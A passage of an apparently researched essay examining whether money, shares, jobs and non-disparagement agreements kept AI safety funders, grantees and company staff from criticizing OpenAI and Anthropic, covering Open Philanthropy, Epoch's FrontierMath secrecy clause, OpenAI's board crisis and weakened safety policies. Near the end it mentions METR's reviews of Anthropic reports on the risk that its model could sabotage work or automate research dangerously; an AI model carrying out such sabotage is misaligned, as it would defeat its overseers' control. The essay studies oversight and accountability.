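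Gleave, who heads FAR AI, is the most informative case. According to Habryka, FAR AI was unhappy because Open Philanthropy kept pushing it to recruit and train people instead of doing research it thought important. But Habryka also listed FAR AI among the groups Open Philanthropy still supported, and by then Gleave had posted most or all of his criticisms. On this one person's account, Open Philanthropy used its influence over FAR AI's research but left Gleave free to criticize the companies.

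Every post on the original list dates from 2024, the earliest from February 12, according to the posts' identification numbers, in which X encodes the time of posting. Excluding the journalists' two posts leaves 27. Of these, 13 appeared between May 17 and June 6, when OpenAI's safety leaders were leaving and its exit agreements were in the news. Another eight appeared between September 25 and October 1, as OpenAI prepared to restructure as a for-profit company and California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill.

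Most of the posts are probably about OpenAI. Stephen Casper of MIT wrote the only entry whose title names Anthropic, an essay on the value of a line of research. The index and the letter each cover several companies. The timing suggests that critics were complaining about particular events more than arguing that a company should shut down.

Muehlhauser's list is good evidence that Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees have criticized the companies, but it does little to rebut the charge that they were slow to do so, because it includes nothing from 2021, 2022 or 2023. A colleague gathering examples in a hurry would find recent ones first, so the gap doesn't prove that nobody spoke earlier. The list also doesn't cover what happened to anyone's grants afterward. Finding out whether criticism costs grantees money would require following the critics' renewals for a few years and comparing them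 with those of similar grantees who kept quiet.

### Groups that avoided the money, and one that signed a secrecy clause

ARC and METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tried to stay independent by limiting their use of Open Philanthropy's money. ARC did this because of a conflict of interest between its founder, Paul Christiano, and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, not because of anything ARC had said about AI companies. Open Philanthropy did support ARC in 2022. METR grew out of an ARC project that received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy that year, and it now has other donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts.

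ARC and METR's caution about funding left other groups even more dependent on Open Philanthropy because, as Habryka observed, a very large fraction of the field's other money was going to those two. A group can protect its independence this way only while few others do the same. METR also still needs the companies to let it test their unreleased models, which no law requires them to do.

Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI and has had Open Philanthropy grants, also took money from OpenAI for FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024 but didn't disclose OpenAI's funding until December, around the time OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of the problems. OpenAI had access to much of the collection, including solutions, though Epoch said the company had verbally agreed not to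 train its models on them.

In January 2025, after complaints about the arrangement on LessWrong, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch acknowledged that the contract had stopped Epoch from disclosing the partnership earlier, and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to be open about it. The contract explains Epoch's silence without any guesswork about motives. Its secrecy clause stopped Epoch from telling readers a fact they needed to judge OpenAI's score, and was more effective at keeping Epoch quiet than any of the vague pressures people attribute to Open Philanthropy. But the clause covered the funding, and there is no sign that it barred Epoch from criticizing OpenAI.

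### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic's public offering in November 2026 could make the company's own people the largest donors to AI safety. Its seven founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based that estimate on the last private share price. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) put the pledges at $112 billion, based on the offering price of $83.

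The company's filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, and doesn't specify who will get the money or when. The founders together control 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and Sataua explains that a founder who gave away 98 percent of their shares would still have a say in how those votes are cast. A founder could therefore be a watchdog's main donor while helping to control the company it watches.

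*Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that other employees have pledged about $23 billion and that the company will add about $53 billion in matching gifts. About $80 billion more would go to Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund, which may support nonprofits or give cash directly to groups of people affected by AI. The matching gifts come as company stock, and *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* (Weinberg) describes their cost to the other shareholders.

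Even a small part of this money would change the field. If employees gave a tenth of the $23 billion to AI safety over ten years, that would be $230 million a year, more than half of what Coefficient Giving spent on it in 2025. Adding a tenth of the matching money would bring the total to about $760 million a year. None of this explains any silence before 2026, and most employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until next spring. More than 1,000 people also signed a statement against Anthropic in the week of the offering, despite the prospect of the money.

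No safety group depends on these gifts yet, but some are much better placed to receive them than others. Coefficient Giving, which already funds Redwood and many similar research groups, is an obvious channel for donors without their own staff, though TNW quotes Berger as saying "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Longview already advises large donors. Many employees will give through donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts that generally pay out only to registered charities. A laboratory that studies how to control AI can easily receive such a gift, but an organization that mainly lobbies for a ban on superintelligence usually can't.

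So the money may favor research over campaigning even if no donor wants to silence anyone. Several people on the EA Forum expect the donors' opinions to have the same effect. One feared that people who consider Anthropic as reckless as its rivals would be pushed out, while the new money hired large numbers of technical researchers who wouldn't cause trouble. That fear assumes the employees agree with their company, but some of them have publicly backed a former colleague's warning about extinction. They might fund criticism that the founders would not.

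A group that criticizes AI companies would also be safer with thousands of separate donors than with one foundation. A group that loses one of 50 equal donors loses 2 percent of its budget, while a group in the position Todd described could lose 80 percent. But Anthropic's employees work together, hold the same stock and may take advice from the same few people, so a report that offends one of them could offend many.

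A fall in Anthropic's share price would hurt all of them at once. The Public Benefit Fund is due to receive about 847 million shares, so each one-dollar drop in the price cuts the value of that stake by almost $850 million. The stock closed at $97.17 on its first day of trading and fell 13 percent on its second. If the price fell because one of Anthropic's models had caused a disaster, the groups best able to investigate would lose part of their funding when they were most needed. A group that kept donated shares would also have a financial reason to hope its findings about Anthropic were favorable.

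## Staff moves, shares and promises not to criticize

Money from AI companies can also reach their critics in ways other than donations. Staff of Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety groups, have married people who work at the companies, taken jobs there and accepted shares. Holden Karnofsky and Joe Carlsmith both moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic and wrote publicly about the conflicts of interest this raised.

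### Karnofsky's two moves

Karnofsky helped to run Open Philanthropy, the field's main funder, through July 2023. His wife, Daniela Amodei, had helped to found Anthropic two years earlier and was one of its leaders. A grantee thinking of criticizing Anthropic could hardly have ignored the marriage, though the people who later questioned Karnofsky about it didn't accuse him of blocking a grant to protect her company.

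In 2024 he left for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank. He gave his reasons in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024). He no longer did much grantmaking, but people were still confused about his role, and he wanted to get away from the power funders have over others. He thought Open Philanthropy would also benefit from more clarity, especially because of his marriage. But he stayed on its board of directors, at least for the time being.

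One commenter thought Karnofsky's conflict of interest would be more alarming at Carnegie, where he might influence national policy. The commenter guessed that Karnofsky was among the ten people who would personally lose the most money if AI development paused, and asked whether he was trying to sell his wife's Anthropic shares. Karnofsky replied that she had no immediate plan to sell or give away all of them, that the decision was hers, and that the shares carried important voting rights. He also said he couldn't claim to be impartial about Anthropic while married to its president, whatever she owned, and called this "a significant conflict of interest that isn't going away". Through her he also had a financial interest in OpenAI, where she used to work.

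Karnofsky said in his defense that he made persistent efforts to tell people he would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that almost everything he advocated would lower the value of the shares, if it affected them at all. Whether his claim about the shares is true depends on what would happen without the policies he advocated. At the time he was working on a framework in which companies would watch for dangerous abilities in their models and pause if they lacked adequate protections. Such a framework burdens Anthropic, but it protects the company's value if it replaces a ban. Karnofsky did say that voluntary commitments were not enough and that regulation should almost certainly end up stricter.

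The public offering has raised the financial stakes since then, and The Week's *Anthropic's multibillionaire founders* (2026) describes the fortunes it created. The argument about voting rights has weakened because, by Mowshowitz's reading of the company's filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the founders now have a special class of share that will let them largely run the company indefinitely.

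Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025. This made his position easier to understand, since people don't usually expect employees to judge their employer independently. In an interview after the move, he declined to speak for the company but described when he personally would stop. If an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would say "I don't want to be a part of this." In less clear cases, he would ask what a pause could accomplish.

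### The terms of Carlsmith's job

*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) gives the fullest account of how a job at an AI company might affect what a person says. Carlsmith joined Open Philanthropy full-time in 2019 and later led the team that investigated how soon advanced AI might arrive and how badly it might go. He left at the end of October 2025 and was due to start at Anthropic in mid-November, helping to design the document that describes how Claude should think and behave. He showed the post to both organizations' communications staff before publishing it, but wrote that he was speaking only for himself.

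He had settled the rules on public writing before he started. Anthropic has to approve anything he publishes specifically about his work there. He can write freely about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he isn't speaking for the company. He also planned to keep its communications staff informally updated about his writing on AI. As he describes them, these terms would let him publish an essay attacking Anthropic's conduct if it contained no confidential information.

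Carlsmith expected that he might still say less than before, because of informal social pressure and because he would be busy. He also knew that public scrutiny of an AI company's employees can make it easier to avoid a subject. If he could not do roughly the writing he wanted, he would consider that a strong reason to leave.

Carlsmith also worried that the company would change his beliefs, because people absorb the opinions of those around them. He planned to stay in touch with people who saw AI differently, but he wouldn't rule out learning things that brought him closer to his new colleagues' views. He had published his main views on AI before he joined, so readers can compare them with what he writes later.

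He thought the technology had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and wrote that Anthropic "has a serious chance of causing or playing an important role in" extinction or the complete disempowerment of humanity. He thought nobody had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that a wiser world would not allow any company, including Anthropic, to try. But he thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm. He didn't think it should shut down alone, because some of its rivals would carry on anyway, although he could imagine a time when it should drop out of the race.

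One commenter thought Carlsmith's post read like a complete case for refusing the job. Another replied that Carlsmith had weighed the objections and answers differently. A third wrote that many Anthropic employees seemed to agree with his statements but that the company's lobbying didn't appear to reflect this, and suggested asking its policy staff whether they agreed.

Someone else asked why Carlsmith hadn't signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed. Carlsmith replied that he wanted to think more about the condition on public support and might still sign.

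He wrote the post partly because he feared people would see his move as an endorsement and trust Anthropic too much. He said he wouldn't feel obliged to defend the company, but he also wouldn't consider it his duty "to speak out every time Anthropic does or says something I disagree with." That is reasonable for one person with a job to do, but if every safety researcher at Anthropic takes the same position, outsiders can learn little from their silence when the company does something questionable.

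### Shares as an incentive

Carlsmith accepted shares in Anthropic, and a LessWrong commenter named Adam asked why. Adam thought that, as a basic precaution, someone whose work might show that a model was too dangerous to release should not stand to lose a lot of money by saying so.

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real, especially for a decision as large as leaving the race. But he was reluctant to turn down so much money. He could donate some of it and help his family, and he valued the freedom and security it would give him. He decided to take the shares for now and reconsider once he understood the job better. He noted that employees paid entirely in cash might also keep quiet to protect their salaries.

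Another Anthropic employee wrote that they had hardly ever thought about the share price when arguing inside the company for something that would cost it money. The employee, who had made a legally binding pledge to give half their shares to charity, suspected that they were biased far more by their colleagues' opinions, a stable and prestigious job, and a wish not to hurt anyone's feelings. A reader pointed out that people don't notice everything that influences them, and the employee accepted that outsiders had little reason to take their word for it.

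The financial incentive to stay silent depends on how much speaking up would lower the company's value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employee owns $2 million in shares. A critical post that lowers the company's value by 0.1 percent would cost the employee $2,000. Persuading the company to stop developing advanced AI would cost the employee $1.6 million if the company's value fell by 80 percent. Shares therefore do little to explain why an employee would stay silent about a broken promise, but they are a strong reason to worry if the people who own them decide whether the company should stop.

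An altruist who promises shares to charity still has a reason to protect their price. The Anthropic employee wrote that the company adds three dollars for every dollar that its relatively early staff donate, on up to half of their shares. An early employee who pledges $1 million in shares can direct $4 million to good causes. If the company also gives shares, a 10 percent fall in the price would cost those causes $400,000. Someone who cared only about the causes would then have four times as much reason to protect the price as someone who planned to spend the $1 million on a house.

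Owning shares might also help an employee persuade colleagues. One commenter imagined a safety researcher telling colleagues that a decision would lower the value of everyone's shares, including the researcher's own, but that the company had to make it anyway. The commenter thought it better to have no stake when speaking to people outside the company, because the public often suspects that warnings of extinction are marketing.

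### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI used shares to restrict speech much more directly. Its employees often got most of their pay as equity, which they earned, or "vested", over time. They assumed they would keep vested equity when they left, just like wages already paid.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024) quotes the terms of a general release that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign. Signers promised not to make disparaging statements that could harm OpenAI's reputation, and to keep the release's terms secret "now and forever". Anyone who broke these promises was liable for all the damages OpenAI might incur. Those who refused to sign faced losing their vested equity, often worth millions of dollars, or losing any chance to sell it.

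In the invented example above, a critical post cost an employee $2,000 by lowering the share price. A departing OpenAI employee with the same $2 million in shares could have lost all of it, a thousand times as much, by refusing to promise not to criticize the company.

The terms varied. An employee from 2017, when OpenAI was only a nonprofit, had no equity to lose but still had to agree to stay silent on leaving. The practice dated back to at least that year, and more than 500 people may have signed such agreements.

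Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to promise not to criticize the company. He expected to lose equity that he estimated was worth about 85 percent of his family's net worth. He remained free to criticize OpenAI, though he still couldn't reveal confidential information.

On May 17, 2024, Piper revealed the agreements in Vox. According to the passage Futurism quotes, they banned former employees from ever criticizing OpenAI, and even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, but he admitted that earlier exit documents had contained a provision for doing so. He wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have," according to *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

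Piper then published leaked documents signed by Altman and other senior executives, as Gizmodo reported. The documents gave the company broad power over former employees' equity. Altman's signature doesn't prove that he knew how OpenAI was using this power, since executives sign many papers without reading them closely, but it does make not knowing harder to excuse.

OpenAI wrote to former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and would not enforce their promises not to criticize the company. If OpenAI did as it said, Kokotajlo would keep his equity, but he had expected to lose it when he refused to sign.

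Some people stayed quiet even after these letters. OpenAI released one former employee from the promise not to criticize it, but not from the promise to keep the agreement secret. Announcing the release would have revealed the agreement, so the former employee asked OpenAI for permission and got it. In other letters, OpenAI said only that it did "not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is weaker than ending it.

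*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* proposed getting around the secrecy by having former employees who were free to speak confirm it publicly, which would make the silence of the others more noticeable. At the time, only five people had publicly reported that OpenAI had released them from non-disparagement agreements, and a few others had said they were never bound by one. Karnofsky, a former member of OpenAI's board, confirmed that he hadn't signed one.

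The post's main concern was former employees who had gone on to evaluate or regulate AI. It listed Paul Christiano, then head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and Jade Leung, chief technology officer of its British counterpart, among those who might be bound by a promise not to criticize. The list did not prove that anyone had signed one, and Chris Painter of METR came off it after reporting that he never had. One commenter argued that evaluators and regulators should avoid disparaging companies anyway, to seem impartial. But a secret personal reason to stay quiet would still matter a great deal if one of them needed to warn the public.

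Some former employees have since criticized OpenAI bluntly. In April 2025, Todor Markov said in a court declaration that Altman was "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about how much he knew of the company's practices. Fortune (2025) reports that the declaration supported a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Markov no longer had the conflict of interest that came with working at OpenAI, but he had a new one because he worked at Anthropic, a competitor.

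### Anthropic's agreements

Anthropic also had secret clauses against criticizing the company. At the end of June 2024, Oliver Habryka wrote that he was confident, from private information, that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant sum to promise never to criticize it and to keep that promise secret. He knew of no case in which Anthropic had threatened to withhold vested equity, but he thought the effect on public discussion was similarly bad.

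Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied for the company in July that it had never made vested equity depend on a promise not to criticize it, but had routinely put such promises in severance agreements, which give departing staff extra money. He said Anthropic was removing these terms from its standard agreements and would not enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

Carlsmith later wrote that the secret agreements had been bad, and that McCandlish's comment seemed to have been misleading, though McCandlish had since clarified it. Carlsmith published this as he was joining Anthropic, which is some evidence that the company tolerates criticism of particular practices.

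Anthropic's agreements put less pressure on departing employees, who gave up only extra money if they turned down severance, than OpenAI's terms, which could take away pay that employees had already earned if they refused to sign. But outsiders couldn't tell whether a former employee of either company had no complaints or had promised not to voice them.

The agreements may help explain why the watchdog groups were slow to criticize the companies. They bound former employees, not the funders and research groups that are the main subject of the complaint, but those groups relied on insiders to know what was happening at the companies. If hundreds of former employees couldn't report anything bad, the groups knew of less to criticize and could easily take the silence as a sign that nothing was wrong.

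### Legal and social silence

In a comment on the canaries post, a prominent former OpenAI employee, evidently Beth Barnes of METR, wrote that she had signed the company's agreement but assumed it didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism. As far as she could recall, the threat of financial penalties had never affected her decisions. She said that signing had probably discouraged her somewhat from speaking, mainly because she wanted companies to trust her to keep her word and to share confidential information with her. She had sold her OpenAI equity in 2023 to avoid a conflict with her work at METR.

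She wrote that she and many other researchers had nevertheless felt unable to criticize the companies honestly except to a few trusted people. She blamed confidentiality agreements first, since these cover anything employees learned at work, whether or not repeating it would be disparaging. Companies could also retaliate informally by becoming less keen to collaborate, enforcing their secrecy rules more strictly against a critic, or making life harder for the critic's colleagues. Finally, many researchers wanted to be neutral experts, not campaigners.

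This is one person's testimony, but describing how the companies can punish critics goes against her interest, because she heads an organization that depends on their cooperation. Her testimony also suggests that ending the promises not to criticize would change less than people hoped, because OpenAI could release all its former employees from those promises and still require them to keep what they had seen secret.

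A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind described "a vague miasma of fear" around speaking publicly. For a time, this person hardly cared whether they stayed at OpenAI, yet they were still afraid of making people angry enough to fire them. Looking back, they often couldn't identify anything concrete that had been worth fearing. Contracts and shares don't explain this fear, so changing the exit documents would not have removed it.

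The companies also control much of what their researchers publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Most of their comments were about how the work would look rather than whether it was right. Some researchers avoided projects that they didn't expect to get approved, so some critical research may never have been done. The employee spoke anonymously for fear of professional retaliation.

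### What serving employees have said

In 2025 two writers on LessWrong urged safety researchers at AI companies to take a public stand. Researchers who believed that the race was dangerous and would prefer an international ban should say so, the writers argued, even if they continued to work at a company. They asked the community to praise those who did and to be deeply skeptical of the motives of those who didn't. Several employees replied:

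| Who replied | Employer | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Leo Gao | OpenAI | Racing to superintelligence before anyone can make it safe seems "really bad"; he wished the world could coordinate to avoid it |
| A colleague of his | OpenAI | Opposed a pause or ban, but wanted staff to feel free to argue for one |
| Another employee | OpenAI | Thought a catastrophe very unlikely in the next few decades; opposed a pause but would support a ban on dangerous superintelligence |
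| An employee who makes models more capable | Anthropic | Thought, with about 70 percent confidence, that a global halt lasting decades would be an improvement |
| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind | Doubted that governments would agree on a ban or carry it out well |

The Anthropic employee said they regularly expressed such views inside the company with few social consequences, but didn't expect this to be true everywhere. Silence is also hard to interpret, because employees who said nothing about a ban might have opposed one, as three of these five did or seemed to. All five discussed the race or possible bans, and none accused their own employer of wrongdoing.

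Nanda gave the clearest defense of saying less in public. He argued that a statement from him would achieve nothing if nobody noticed it, and otherwise might lead senior managers to see safety researchers as "radical troublemakers" and listen to them less. He didn't think a company would fire someone for a single remark, but it might stop letting them talk to journalists. Companies also often demand the right to edit podcast interviews. He advised people to assume that anyone who represents a large company in public isn't fully speaking their mind.

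Nate Soares of MIRI replied that researchers who appeared on podcasts under such rules gave the public the false impression that scientists had things under control. If a company wouldn't let them mention that the whole situation was crazy, he thought they should consider leaving and announce the reason. He guessed that even 12 respected people at one company could change what others there felt able to say. Nanda doubted that even 50 out of thousands of employees would join in, and preferred a well-argued internal memo. Soares agreed that brave attempts to change opinion inside a company might do more good than a public statement by someone little known.

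This disagreement is partly about whom the researcher is trying to influence. A memo may persuade a manager, but it won't help a lawmaker understand why the people building AI seem so calm if it is so dangerous.

Two Anthropic employees went further in September 2026 by publicly agreeing with the warning Jacob Coxon gave when he resigned. Coxon had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani 2026). *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan 2026) treats the two colleagues' support as new, since researchers had resigned with similar warnings before.

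Confidentiality rules still give a company a lot of power, as OpenAI showed three weeks later when it fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. The researchers say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, while the company says they mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). They also said the firings would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns, and OpenAI responds to that claim in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (CBS News, 2026).

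California law would probably not protect them. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI explains in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan 2026) that it generally protects whistleblowers who go to the government, the police or someone inside their company, but not those who go to journalists or private groups. Bullock thought the law probably shouldn't cover disclosures to AI safety organizations, and he withheld judgment on the firings because he didn't know what the researchers had shared. Whether or not the firings were justified, employees who want to give a watchdog group evidence of wrongdoing now know they could be fired for it.

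### People who might want a job

People who have never worked at an AI company might also hold back criticism because they hope to get a job at one. A commenter on Carlsmith's post put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000 a year. Transformer reports that the average computer science doctoral student earns roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. Competition to enter the field is also fierce, with applications to MATS, a program that trains new safety researchers, rising about twentyfold in three years. 80,000 Hours has advertised jobs at the companies alongside jobs at independent groups, so a reader could easily see both as steps in one career.

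Carlsmith listed a reduced willingness to speak out against Anthropic among the possible harms of having so many of the community's talented people work there. He decided to join anyway because he thought he could do his particular work best there.

The evidence that the hope of a job silences people is almost all anecdotal, and some of the best-documented cases suggest the opposite. Anthropic hired Carlsmith after he had spent years writing about how AI might destroy humanity, and it hired Markov, who had harshly criticized a rival. But warning about AI in general or attacking a competitor may not hurt an applicant's chances at Anthropic. A better test would be a case in which someone accused Anthropic of dishonesty and then applied for a job there.

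A researcher could look for a wider pattern by comparing dated posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum with the employment histories that many people publish. If job hopes discourage criticism, people who later joined Anthropic should have criticized it less in the years before they joined than people of similar age and skill who never joined, but the two groups should have criticized OpenAI about as often. That pattern could also arise because people who already admire Anthropic are more likely to apply. The companies' records of rejected applicants would help to separate these explanations. If those applicants grew harsher only after the rejection, hope had probably kept them quiet, though some might simply be bitter.

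## What private access to the companies achieved

Staying on good terms with AI companies makes sense only if people the companies trust can change what the companies do. Effective altruists had their best chance to test this at OpenAI, where people from the movement sat on the board for more than six years.

### The seat on OpenAI's board

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory just over a year old. As part of the deal, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, was to oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy said in its public write-up that the case for the grant depended on this partnership, because it gave the funder a chance to influence how a leading laboratory approached safety.

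The write-up also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario and Christiano, who were both then at OpenAI. The disclosure let readers judge the conflict of interest but didn't remove it, since Karnofsky would now oversee safety work done partly by his future brother-in-law.

Open Philanthropy's grant gave it leverage over OpenAI only briefly. OpenAI later reported that its nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, so the grant was roughly a fifth of the total. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion, more than thirty times the size of the grant, and OpenAI could then easily do without Open Philanthropy's money.

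It is hard to say what Karnofsky achieved on OpenAI's board. In 2018 OpenAI published a charter promising to stop competing with and start helping any safety-minded project that came close to building AGI first. In 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money but capped their returns and left the nonprofit's board in control. Open Philanthropy would have welcomed the promise and the board's control, but there is no public evidence that either depended on him.

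He left the board in 2021, the year his wife helped found Anthropic. Helen Toner joined that September. She had worked at Open Philanthropy and was by then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy funded. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur with ties to EA, had been a director since 2018. Both women shared Open Philanthropy's concern about AI risk, though neither formally represented it.

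### Toner's paper and Altman's removal

In October 2023, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Toner published *Decoding Intentions*, a report on how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable. They recommended costly signals, statements or actions that leave the sender worse off if they don't follow through. They argued that Anthropic had sent such a signal by holding back its chatbot Claude until another company released something similar. OpenAI had published a frank account of the risks of its GPT-4 model, but the three thought the earlier release of ChatGPT had overshadowed it and pushed rivals to hurry.

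The paper angered Sam Altman. According to The New York Times, he told colleagues that he had reprimanded Toner and that the paper was dangerous to OpenAI because the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote.

He was right about that, and it shows one drawback of holding a board seat. An ordinary academic could have published the same comparison without much trouble, but a director who did so risked her place on the board. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had lied to other directors to get her removed. A person familiar with his side told The New Yorker that Altman admitted being "ham-fisted" about trying to remove a director but denied manipulating the board.

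The conflict predated the paper. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a fellow director, testified in 2025 that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. On November 17, 2023, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, voted Altman out. They announced only that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board.

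Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Sutskever signed it too, and said he regretted his part in the board's actions. Altman returned within five days. Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers.

### What the seat was worth

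The directors had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive, which Open Philanthropy might have hoped for in 2017. But they couldn't make the dismissal last, because the employees and Microsoft could rebuild the company somewhere else.

Even a seat on OpenAI's board didn't reliably keep its holder informed. Toner said that the board learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. The journalist Keach Hagey reported that Altman once told the directors that a joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4, but when Toner asked for proof, she found that it had approved only one. The access had some value, because it let a director catch a false statement that an outside critic could not have caught. But the public heard about it only years later, too late to help the board.

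The board badly hurt its own position by not explaining why it had removed Altman. Employees had to choose between Altman, whom they knew, and a board that gave no examples to support its accusation against him. Emmett Shear, whom the board had appointed interim chief executive, said publicly that it had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. Hagey reported that the directors felt unable to reveal that some of their most detailed evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who was also among those asking them to explain themselves.

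The board might have failed even if it had fully explained its decision. Employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and many could have lost a lot of money if the company collapsed. Microsoft also had reasons to want Altman back. But the outcome was undecided for several days, and the board did not make its case in that time.

Years of restraint may have made it harder for the directors to make their case. If groups that distrusted OpenAI's leaders had said so publicly and given examples, employees and journalists would have had some reason to take the directors seriously. Instead, the accusation came as a surprise, and the people best able to confirm it were bound by confidentiality or by promises not to criticize the company.

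In March 2024, OpenAI summarized an outside law firm's review, which found that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The review attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI did not publish the full report. That May, Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist that companies' self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit, and they called for regulation. They had held about as much influence inside an AI company as anyone in the movement ever has.

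### Gains claimed for quiet work

Muehlhauser's examples of progress made mostly out of public view include the companies' safety policies, the network of government AI safety institutes, the European Union's code of practice for AI models, and export controls on chips. Governments imposed the export controls, and the code helps companies comply with a law, so friendly relations with OpenAI contributed little to either. The safety policies are a better test of private influence.

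In September 2023, Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy, in which it promised to strengthen its precautions as its models gained more dangerous abilities, and to pause training if the precautions fell behind. METR, then a project of the Alignment Research Center, had helped develop the idea. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind the next May. Friendly relations probably mattered, because a company is unlikely to let people it distrusts help write the rules for its own research. The companies also faced public pressure from the British government, which asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

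The companies have since loosened several of these promises. OpenAI's revised policy of April 2025 allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In 2023 it had promised to use 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then for controlling superintelligence, but Fortune reported in 2024 that the team responsible never got that much. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, about a week before releasing a model that had to meet it. In February 2026, according to Time, it dropped its central promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. The new policy relied more on published risk reports.

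The history is evidence against the claim that private persuasion produces lasting restraint, since the companies could withdraw whatever they had granted. But critics can still quote a weakened policy, and lawmakers can turn voluntary practice into law. In 2025 California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish and follow safety frameworks from January 2026. People who had spent years working on the voluntary versions can fairly claim some credit for the law.

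Restraint did less to bring about the government institutes. In April 2023 the investor Ian Hogarth published an essay in the Financial Times urging the world to slow the race to "God-like AI". Two months later, the British government put him in charge of the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute. His public alarm evidently didn't disqualify him, and it didn't keep the companies from working with the institute, although a government can offer them things that a nonprofit can't. The American institute followed an executive order that required developers to report safety tests of their most powerful models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names that year.

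Testing before release began as a favor, and personal ties helped testers get access but did not secure them enough time to test the models properly. OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, founded by former OpenAI researcher Christiano, try early versions of GPT-4 before its launch in March 2023. Companies later promised governments similar access, but Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading ones had not yet given it to the British institute. OpenAI and Anthropic signed formal agreements with the American institute in August 2024. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days, compared with several months for GPT-4.

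### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's recent work shows whether a group can publish criticism and keep its access. METR takes no payment from the companies, but several give it access and free use of their models. In March 2026, it reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, and expected the company to update the public version to match the later one (METR 2026).

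In May, METR (2026) was harsher about another Anthropic report, which concluded that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its small sample and how it framed its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including METR's own tests.

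Anthropic showed METR a revised version, and METR expected the public report to change accordingly. Defenders of access hope for this sort of result, and it helped that METR published both its original criticism and its updated review. But Anthropic's argument depended heavily on internal tests and monitoring that it hadn't published, and according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR did not consider whether leaving them out was appropriate.

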